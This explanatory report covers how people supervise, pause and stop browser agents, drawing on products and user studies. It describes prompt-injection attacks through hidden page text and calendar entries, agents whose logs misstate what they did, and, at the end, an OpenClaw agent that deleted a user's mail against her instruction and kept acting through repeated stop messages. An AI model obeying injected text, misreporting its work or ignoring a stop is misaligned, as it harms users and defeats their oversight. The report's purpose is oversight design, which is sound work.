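# Pausing, taking over and handing back control of browser agents

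## How a browser agent works and how a person can control it

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating a web browser step by step. The user asks it in ordinary language to do something, such as compare hotel prices or fill in a long form, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through websites to do it. A task can take a few minutes or a few hours, and during that time the user may want to look at what the agent is doing, correct it, do part of the work themselves, or cancel the task. How much of this the user can do depends on how the agent works, where its browser runs and which controls the product offers.

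Even a small task like booking a seat on a commuter shuttle involves most of the difficulties of sharing control with a browser agent. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. She agrees on the booking link and pick-up spot with the agent beforehand, interrupts it to choose a different seat, and enters her payment details when it prompts her. If the site also required a login, as many do, she would have three reasons to step in: the password is secret, the choice of seat depends on her preference, and the payment is hard to reverse.

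Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research that shows the agent's messages next to the browser it operates. The user and the agent first agree on an editable plan (co-planning). The user can then pause the agent, work in its browser and let it resume.

### One step of the loop

The agent works in a repeating cycle, and each turn of the cycle is a step. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides a step into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, uses it and earlier screenshots to work out what to do next, and acts through a virtual mouse or keyboard. The cycle then repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs something from the user. In the shuttle booking, one step might be a click on tomorrow's date. The site then loads a seat map, which appears in the next step's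 screenshot.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the agent chooses an action a_t based on the user's goal g, the constraints c (such as a price limit), the latest observation o_t, and an internal state h_t, which holds what the agent has kept from earlier steps. Different kinds of intervention change different terms in this policy.

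Many agents observe a page by reading its structure instead of a screenshot. They read either the DOM (the tree of buttons, fields and text from which the browser builds the page) or the accessibility tree, a simplified version that browsers produce for screen readers. The structure lets the agent specify exactly which button it means. With a screenshot, the model has to locate the button in the image, and small targets or an unusual layout can cause mistakes. Some systems use both the structure and screenshots.

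An agent may be working from an old version of the page. Chen and colleagues point out that relevant state can be hidden, delayed or out of date by the time the agent acts. If another passenger takes the seat between the agent's screenshot and its click, the agent clicks on a page that has since changed.

Agents also use different levels of action. Clicks and keystrokes work on almost any site but depend on accurate aim and timing. Higher-level actions, such as a browser command or a script, combine many clicks into one operation. They are often easier to log, but a mistake in one can do more damage. Low-level actions can still have serious consequences, and a single click on "Pay" is probably the most consequential action in the booking. Halting the agent prevents the payment only if it happens before that click, since a later halt does not return the money.

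The loop has a weakness that the user can't remove by writing the request more carefully. The same model may read the user's instruction, the shuttle company's timetable and a stranger's review of the service. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which is text placed in a page or message so that an agent treats it as an instruction. The text can sit in invisible elements of a page, where a person watching the screen wouldn't see it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another site.

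According to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, the browser maker Brave found that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser followed commands hidden in websites and disclosed sensitive user data. In another case, somebody injected instructions into Google's Gemini through a calendar entry. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, treats injection through web content as the main new threat to every browser with an agent.

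### Products since 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for its Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could take control of its remote browser at any point. They had good reason to, since the underlying model completed 58.1% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses imitation websites, compared with 78.2% for people. In OpenAI's own trials, it completed a detailed search for a townhouse three times out of ten. These figures are nearly two years old and the product no longer exists, but studies from that period observed people supervising agents of roughly this quality.

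On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator and its web research tool into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said users could interrupt the agent to clarify or change the task without losing progress, pause it, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and keep the partial results. On 28 January 2026 Google announced auto browse, an agent inside Chrome, as a preview for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States (Tabriz, *The new era of browsing*).

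Of the three, only auto browse still exists under its own name in December 2026. It came to Chrome on Android in May, and *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google has now opened it to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India. OpenAI has closed the Operator site and withdrawn ChatGPT agent. It refers users to ChatGPT Work, a broader agent launched on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*). The part of ChatGPT Work that operates websites remotely is called "cloud browser".

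OpenAI also released its own browser, Atlas, for macOS in October 2025. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* gives 9 August 2026 as the target date for shutting it down. Descriptions of "Operator's takeover mode" or "agent mode" therefore refer to controls that OpenAI has since rebuilt in another product.

### Where the browser runs

The model behind a commercial agent usually runs in the provider's data centre, but the browser can run elsewhere, and its location determines which accounts and data the agent can access. For example, auto browse's model runs in the cloud, but its clicks happen on the user's own device, as 9to5Google (2026) reported at the launch. McNeal's description of auto browse as cloud-based therefore applies to the model, not the clicks.

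A browser on the provider's remote machine starts out empty. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, its agent does not use the open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or existing sign-ins from the user's personal browser. The task can continue after the employee closes her laptop. But a website may block the remote browser even though it works on her own computer, and then the agent cannot book the shuttle.

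The remote browser starts empty, but when the user signs in to a site there, the site keeps a session, which lets her return without entering the password again. The agent can use that session in later tasks until it expires or she clears it. During that time, an injected instruction could make the agent misuse the account, even though the browser runs on a remote machine. The isolation still protects accounts she has never signed in to there.

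An isolated container is a closed-off environment, on the user's computer or on a server, where programs can access only the files and network connections they have been granted. Like a browser on the provider's machine, a browser in a container has no logins of its own, but the person or organisation running the container chooses which folders to share and which sites to allow. If nothing is shared, a misled agent can do little to the computer outside. It can still do harm on any website where the user has logged in through the container's browser, because the shuttle company's server cannot detect that the payment came from inside a container.

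An agent has the most access from the start when it works in the user's own browser. Auto browse works across the user's open tabs and, with permission, can use Google's password manager to sign in to sites. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* describes a second Google agent that reaches the user's signed-in accounts the same way. This is convenient in the shuttle example because the employee is probably already logged in, but the same browser may also be logged in to her bank.

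Parker singles out agents that run in a local browser with logged-in sites as the ones that could do severe damage if compromised. To limit this risk, Chrome restricts the agent to sites that a separate check has found relevant to the task. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act, while the full design also has a set of sites it may only read.

Some products fall between these types. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser on the user's computer that keeps its own browser state and lets the person and the agent see the same page. OpenAI also offers an extension that lets ChatGPT work in the user's ordinary Chrome. Because one brand name can cover very different degrees of access, users need to know which browser an agent is using for a task to know what it can access.

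### Four states and the events between them

A task is always in one of four states: the agent is acting, the task is paused, the person is acting in the agent's browser, or the task has ended. The controls differ in which state they lead to.

| Event | From | To | In the shuttle booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Agent acting | Paused | The employee sees the wrong date and halts the agent |
| Question | Agent acting | Paused | The agent asks whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat |
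| Request for approval | Agent acting | Paused | The agent has the payment ready and waits for a yes or no |
| Resume, answer or approval | Paused | Agent acting | She replies, and the agent continues |
| Takeover | Agent acting or paused | Person acting | She opens the seat map and picks the seat herself |
| Handback | Person acting | Agent acting | She returns the browser, and the agent goes on to the payment |
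| Stop | Any of the other three | Ended | She decides to drive and cancels the task |
| Completion or failure | Agent acting | Ended | The agent reports the booking, or a step that it cannot get past |

After a pause the same task can continue, but after a stop the employee has to begin a new one, even though the two feel alike when clicked. ChatGPT's cloud browser has handled login pages both ways. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent could not sign in anywhere, and a task ended when it reached a login page. That has since changed, Notebookcheck reported, and the agent now pauses at the login page and waits for the user. It can therefore finish the shuttle booking, which it would previously have abandoned there.

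An approval is a yes or no to one action the agent has proposed but not yet performed. A question is a request for information or a preference the agent lacks. Both leave the task paused, and people can easily confuse them. For example, if the agent asks which seat the person wants, the answer "window" does not authorise it to pay for that seat.

A pause by itself changes nothing in Chen and colleagues' formula and only delays the next step. A message such as "take the 8:30 instead" changes the goal or the constraints, and the agent may be able to take it into account without a formal pause. Refusing approval blocks the action a_t after the model has chosen it. In a takeover, the person acts on the page directly, so the agent next observes changes it did not make. All of these are interventions, acts by which a person changes the course of a running task.

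Designers can handle the same step, such as a login, with a takeover, a pause or a request for approval. ChatGPT agent asked the user to take over the remote browser and type the password, and the system took no screenshots during the takeover. The cloud browser shows a sign-in form during a pause, so the user doesn't have to operate the browser. Auto browse can ask for permission to have the password manager sign in, so the user only has to approve the login.

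A model other than the acting agent can also trigger a change of state. Operator had a second model that could pause the task when it detected suspicious content on the screen. In Chrome, a separate model checks each proposed action, and control returns to the user if it repeatedly rejects them.

### Oversight and control

Oversight means being able to know what the agent is doing, and control means being able to change it. Chrome, as Parker describes it, offers both. A work log lists each step as it happens, and the user can pause to take over or stop the agent at any time. A user can also have one without the other. If the log arrives only after the payment, the employee can see everything the agent did, but too late to influence the booking. If she starts the task from her phone and puts the phone away, she can still intervene but won't know when she needs to.

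Sources disagree about how closely users should monitor a browser agent. Jacobs writes in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that users need not monitor the process, because Chrome alerts them when a task is complete or needs permission. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls monitoring the most important protection against risk and says Google's safeguards are not meant to replace it. Google's advice is safer, because Chrome can only alert users to problems it has detected.

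A browser agent can also offer a control that doesn't work when a person needs it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the agent asking the reviewer to take over at times when the interface had frozen. The reviewer knew exactly what the agent needed but could not do it.

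## Watching the agent work and noticing its errors

Before a user can correct or stop an agent, she has to notice that something has gone wrong. A product can help by showing her which pages the agent opened, what it clicked and what it typed. But she also has to understand whether those actions serve the task. Suppose the employee booking a shuttle watches the agent choose the 8:30 departure, pick a window seat and open the payment page. She could see every click and still not realize that the 8:30 leaves from a different stop on Fridays.

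She lacks what researchers who study people working with machines call situation awareness. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as noticing what happened, understanding its significance and anticipating what may follow. A display of clicks mostly helps her notice what happened. To realise that the stop is wrong, she also needs a fact from the timetable, which may have been on the screen for two seconds or not at all.

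### What live views and traces show

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, combines the main kinds of display: a live view of the browser and a trace, which records the agent's plans, actions, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find errors with these displays. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, and most of their findings are unfavorable to it.

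A live view shows the page itself, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. But it shows only the part of the page the browser is currently displaying, and a user who looks away for a minute can't go back to see what they missed. It also doesn't show why the agent clicked something.

A step list records the whole sequence of actions and usually includes a reason for each one, but the model writes this text and can get it wrong. In one of the Magentic-UI sessions, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. She believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. She could have caught the mistake by comparing the log with the live view, which is a good reason for a product to offer both.

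Summaries make a long list of steps readable by collapsing many of them into a sentence, but they tend to leave out errors in individual steps. "Checked the ticket prices" could describe an agent that found all the prices or one that guessed the last of them.

Screenshots are harder to dispute, but they can also fail to show the user what the agent used. Magentic-UI sometimes took a screenshot before the page had finished loading. It also cited text below the part of the page in the screenshot, since an agent that reads the page's structure doesn't need to scroll.

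### Errors that people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first gave Magentic-UI to twelve employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with AI agents. Each participant ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked whether the person and the agent together had got the right result, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

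| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site in a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the pizza task, anyone can recognise the result in the cart. The other two tasks depend on details that are easy to overlook. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll through the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

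The aquarium also charged Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent had left the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants complained that the trace was long, repetitive and hard to follow again after missing a part. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time, but users who do it will miss an estimated price that looks like a real one.

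Some results were also hard to call right or wrong. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. One participant received five of six recipes, saw that one was missing and considered five good enough. A more accurate agent would still face choices like these, so better models alone won't make review unnecessary.

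### Three shorter traces and a combined interface

If length is the problem, a shorter trace should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs with twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The participants saw a task that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had already finished, and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

The Flowchart design showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Citation gave a short written answer with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer rather than the sequence of actions, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below these, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership covers no guests.

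When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 9 out of 23 times (39%) with the Flowchart design, 12 out of 23 (52%) with Citation and 15 out of 23 (65%) with Specification. Each design had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks. Specification also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others.

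The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable because it had visited the right kind of site and followed a logical order, as they would have done. A flowchart shows these steps but gives little sign of whether the agent read the right number on the site. Yet participants who saw only requirements felt lost without the sequence of steps and went back to the full trace more often.

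The final interface therefore combined the two, keeping Magentic-UI's full trace and adding the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark one whose status was unknown, and a red cross one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The agent now ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models.

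Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages with the new and the old interface. The standard deviation s measures how widely single results vary around their average, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. For example, participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 and multiplying by J gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

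| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

So participants found errors faster, were hardly more accurate, and felt surer of themselves when they were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48 per interface. The published averages suggest that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two additional correct judgments came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

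The ticks are a plausible explanation for the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. A real product would probably have the same problem whenever its checking model relies on the agent's description of events.

With only twelve participants, the results are little more than a guide to what to investigate next. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −1.5 to 0.1 for the time saving, so the saving could be very large or zero. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be a substantial benefit or some harm. For confidence it starts at 0.01, just above zero. The researchers also split the results into several subgroups, which raises the chance that one of them shows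 a large effect by luck. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences between the interfaces.

### Silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of programmers, shows more precisely where checking fails. It began with interviews of twelve regular users of generative AI. Some said they knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, typically when an answer turned out to be obviously wrong. One described repeatedly asking an AI to fix things without reading any of its output, so a long exchange doesn't prove that the user was checking carefully.

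The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests because of a defect in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success. Time was a better indicator of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

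In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the work beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases, the additional checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases, a participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant didn't recognise what it meant.

One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants had to think of what might be wrong before they could test for it, and programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

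Visible failures seemed to make participants more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, people who use an agent that is usually right will gradually stop checking its work.

The success rate of 28 in 71 is not a sound estimate for browsing, because it mostly reflects which defects the researchers planted. Within the study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The sequence of checking probably does carry over. A page that reads "Booking confirmed" is like a passing test, because it shows that a booking exists but not whether it is for the right stop. To catch a wrong stop, the employee would have to suspect it, look it up and understand what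 she finds.

A browser agent's work is easier to check than code in one respect, because users know their own plans better than a programmer knows unfamiliar code. But it is harder to test, because a programmer can run code twenty times with different inputs, while a user can't pay for a shuttle twenty times to see what happens.

### Why supervisors fall out of the loop

Psychologists described this difficulty long before there were AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors who must handle the hard cases when the automation fails, without the practice they used to get from doing the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris named a related difficulty in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). People who no longer carry out a task themselves lose track of its state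 and are then slow or unable to step in.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents worsen both overload and loss of skill in the people who oversee them. An agent produces plans, reasons and actions faster than the user can read them, and she has to judge each one while pursuing her own goal. Overload encourages her to rely on quick impressions, and over months of use she may also lose the skill to judge the agent's work.

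Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from coding. For browser agents, the risk of losing track of a task deserves more weight than the risk of losing skills. People don't forget how to book a shuttle after delegating it a few times, but they can lose track of the state of a task within minutes, as did the participants who returned to a Magentic-UI trace and couldn't work out what had happened. Latency makes this more likely because people don't want to sit and watch a slow agent. Most participants in that first study wanted to do something else while the agent worked, and leaving tasks to run unwatched is one of the main attractions of an agent.

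### Watching an agent on deceptive pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to watch an agent more closely on websites with dark patterns. These are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box for sharing personal data that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 websites modelled on well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern.

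They first ran six agents on these sites on their own. No agent explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 patterns, and agents often didn't act on the ones they recognised. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted in its reasoning that a box for sharing information was already ticked, concluded that it didn't need to touch the box, and moved on. In another task it saw an unwanted duplicate in the cart but still went to the checkout. A user reading the trace would have found both errors recorded as routine progress.

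In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The supervision was simulated using recorded videos of Operator, shown beside its written plan. Participants could pause the video, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to reject them.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table of results shows that supervised runs avoided the pattern more often than people working alone in only ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Some gains were large. With pre-ticked boxes, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. Participants often avoided the pattern by ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without having identified the trick.

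It is also unclear how much of the gain came from supervision. The supervised runs were compared with people working alone, and they used Operator, the best of the six agents. Without a supervisor, Operator had avoided the pattern in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask in the other five. A person's judgment mattered most in those five, where the supervised runs avoided the pattern between 25% and 82% of the time. On a site that pretended registration was compulsory, supervisors avoided the pattern 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone.

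Supervisors also noticed dark patterns less often, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people looked at the part of the page where the agent was working. One participant said of a product the agent had clicked, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the plan and the browser and often missing the agent's actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention away from the page.

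The 22 participants risked none of their own money, and they probably paid closer attention during an hour of paid supervision than people would during an evening at home. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a live view alone protects people, because the view directs their attention to the steps the agent takes, and the evidence of an error may be elsewhere.

### Operator's watch mode

OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it closely and catch mistakes directly on particularly sensitive sites, such as email or financial services. OpenAI kept the requirement for certain high-risk sites when it moved Operator to a model based on o3. ChatGPT agent also had a watch mode, which paused the agent when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*.

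Such a rule ensures that someone is present when the agent opens a message it shouldn't, but not that the person understands what is on the screen. Software can detect a mouse movement or an open window, but most participants in the programming study missed the silent defects even though they were active.

ChatGPT's cloud browser has no obvious successor to watch mode and can keep working after the user leaves. OpenAI says the agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and doesn't list the user's absence as a reason. Certain sites could still have a special rule. For ordinary tasks, OpenAI has moved from requiring the user's continuous attention to calling her back at particular moments, which works only if the agent recognises those moments.

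### Having a model search the trace

Another model could read the trace and point out the few decisions that deserve the user's attention. Sun and colleagues tested such monitors on software projects. The part of their benchmark closest to everyday supervision used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had eventually objected to something the agent did. The monitor received only the record from before the objection and had to find the decision that the user later objected to, along with the evidence for it.

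Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganises the record before the monitor reads it. Fixed rules, not a language model, group the entries into units containing what the user demanded, what the agent did and how it responded. The rules then arrange the units by task and link each one to its source. In the shuttle booking, a unit might contain the request to arrive before nine, the click on a departure and the agent's message saying it had found a suitable one. The monitor still has to judge whether that departure arrives before nine.

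With the original record, the eight models tested found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. With the reorganised record, every model improved, and the range was 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average with the original record fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third. Reorganising the record raised that average on the longest third by about eleven percentage points.

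These models date from 2026 and include GPT-5.6 Sol, so long traces remain difficult even for recent systems. The best monitors found no correct evidence in about four out of ten sessions. Sun and colleagues also tried the method on five research tasks carried out by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the review revealed that a test of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a stored response. The five cases illustrate the idea, but the researchers did not measure whether the monitor helps people make better decisions.

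Applying it to browsing would require the product to save pages as the agent saw them. A monitor can reopen the files in a software project, but a web page may show a different price an hour later.

### An attack that leaves the page looking normal

A person watching the live view can't see a prompt injection in invisible text. Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in a review of the shuttle company, and the employee's agent reads the structure of the page, including the hidden text. She sees an ordinary review, both in the live view and in the trace's screenshots, and a summary would probably state that the agent had read customer opinions.

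She can notice a change in the agent's behaviour. If the hidden text sends it to her email, the live view shows an inbox in the middle of a shuttle booking. Tang and colleagues found that their participants typically stepped in at the first sign of unexpected behaviour. But she has only a few seconds to do so, and she must be watching the live view.

A more careful attacker would leave the route unchanged. They could use the hidden text to tell the agent to prefer a more expensive operator, and the agent would then compare, choose and book in the normal order. It might give better reviews as its reason. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions, so this explanation can't show whether the hidden text influenced the choice. The whole process would look reasonable, which is what persuaded people to accept wrong answers in the Magentic-UI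 studies.

A trace could help if it kept all the text the agent received and marked the parts the browser doesn't display. Few users would read it, but a monitor could. For the user, a better check is something that doesn't depend on the agent, such as looking up the other operator's price herself.

### A user who cannot see the screen

Blind users can't use a live view or screenshots unless someone or something describes them. They can follow a text trace with a screen reader, software that reads the contents of the screen aloud. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study mentioned this advantage, but none of the studies described here tested text traces with blind users.

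The weaknesses of traces would probably affect a screen reader user more. A sighted person can skim forty steps and stop at the one that looks odd, but a screen reader reads them out one at a time. A short list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the details, should work better in speech than a full log. However, hearing "completed" for an item would falsely reassure the user, as the green ticks do on screen.

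The more serious loss is the ability to check the agent's work independently. The participant who believed the log's list of three items could have looked at the cart. A blind user can do the equivalent if the agent works in her own browser, where her screen reader can read the page directly. If the product sends her only a moving image of a remote browser, she has to rely on the agent's account of its own work. To make checking possible, such a product would also need to send the page's accessibility tree. Morae, a research agent designed for blind users, takes a different approach and pauses when the user has a choice to make.

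## Pausing, redirecting and stopping a running task

A user who notices an error still has to halt the agent before the error takes effect. Suppose the employee booking a shuttle sees the agent pick Thursday instead of Friday and presses pause. The pause button can't reach everything that is running, though she probably expects everything to freeze, like a paused video. The model that chooses the next action, the software that passes the action on, the browser, and the shuttle company's server all run at the same time.

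### What a pause has to do

A pause must first keep further actions from reaching the browser. The model may be halfway through working out its next click when the employee presses the button, but this does no harm as long as the software holds the click back. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. A pause relies on this distinction, so it works even if the model receives no signal that the task is paused.

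If an action is already under way, the software must either let it finish or cancel it. A single click is over before anyone can react, but typing a long message or running a script takes longer, and cancelling partway can leave a field half filled. A reasonable rule is to let short actions finish and to stop long ones where the page is in a known state, such as between two form fields.

The agent may also be working where the user isn't looking, such as in a second tab where it compares prices, so a stop may have to cover more than the user can see. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the command "/stop" ends the current run, clears the messages waiting for the agent and stops any helper agents the run started.

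Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background requires a separate command. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to run that command, so stopping these programs depends on the model.

To resume the task later, the software has to save the user's goal and limits, the agent's place in the plan and the open tabs. It also has to record which actions the browser has sent and which of them the website has confirmed. Developers could easily overlook this record, because a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a sent action was confirmed. The display should change from "pausing" to "paused" only once no action is running, since a user who sees "paused" will assume she can look away.

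In Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues animate the agent's actions in the browser so that the user sees a click before it happens. This gives her a moment to press pause, which she would not have with a faster agent.

### Payments, half-finished forms and expired pages

Pausing an agent just after it clicks "Pay" is too late to stop the payment, because the browser has already sent the request to the company's server. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the documentation for a small agent project's emergency stop, lists network requests already sent among the feature's limitations.

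The software can still prevent a second payment. If the confirmation page never loads, the agent resumes in front of the same "Pay" button and would click it again if it went only by the page. The saved record should therefore mark the payment as sent with an unknown result, and the agent should look for a booking or a charge before trying again. Many payment services give each attempt a unique code so that they can ignore a repeat, but the agent can't tell from the page whether a site does this.

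It can be hard to tell how much of a half-finished form has already reached the server. If all the fields are on one unsubmitted page, usually nothing has left the browser, although some sites save each field as it is filled in. If the form has several pages, the server already has the earlier ones. In a shuttle booking, for example, the company may already be holding a seat, which stays on hold during a pause until a timer on the server runs out.

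If the employee stops the task instead, she may find a few minutes later that her abandoned booking is blocking the seat she wants. The agent could release the seat, but it would have to keep acting after she told it to stop. It's better for the agent to halt first and then offer to release the seat.

A pause can also cut off typing, leaving a price limit of "12" where the agent meant to enter "120". When the agent resumes, it should reread the field rather than just type the missing character, especially if the user changed something during the pause.

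The page may also go out of date during a long pause. The site may have logged the user out, raised a price or given a seat to someone else. An agent always risks acting on an out-of-date page, but a pause can increase the page's age from a few seconds to an hour.

The agent should therefore look at the page again and compare it with the user's limits before doing anything else. Reloading a page that followed a submitted form may send the form again, so opening the list of bookings in a new tab is safer.

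### Redirecting the agent with a message

Users often want to change what the agent is doing without stopping it. For example, a user might type "take the 8:30 instead" while the agent is working on the 8:00 departure. The software then has to decide when to pass the message to the model, and OpenClaw offers four settings for this.

| Setting | What happens to "take the 8:30 instead" |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The model reads it at the next opportunity and continues the task |
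| Follow-up | The agent finishes booking the 8:00 and then reads it |
| Collect | The message also waits until the end, and the software combines it with others |
| Interrupt | The software ends the current run and starts a new one |

With the follow-up setting, the correction arrives after the payment, so it suits additional requests, such as "and then book the return trip", but not corrections. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes the same choice for a coding agent, where steering is also the default.

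Steering isn't immediate either. A model can request several operations at once, and OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that the software carries out the whole batch before it adds the user's message to the model's input. If the model has requested three clicks together and the last one is "Pay", a message the employee sends after the first click won't reach the model until the software has clicked "Pay".

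A stop typed into the chat may take the same route. The message waits for the current batch to finish, and then the model reads it and decides what to do. It will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. The software can instead recognise the word "stop" and end the run without involving the model. The user can't easily tell which will happen, because she types into the same box either way.

### The OpenClaw incident of February 2026

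Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had been using OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and not to act until she told it to. The agent began deleting her mail anyway, according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February. It used terminal commands rather than a browser, but she was supervising it by chat, as people often do with browser agents.

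Her screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

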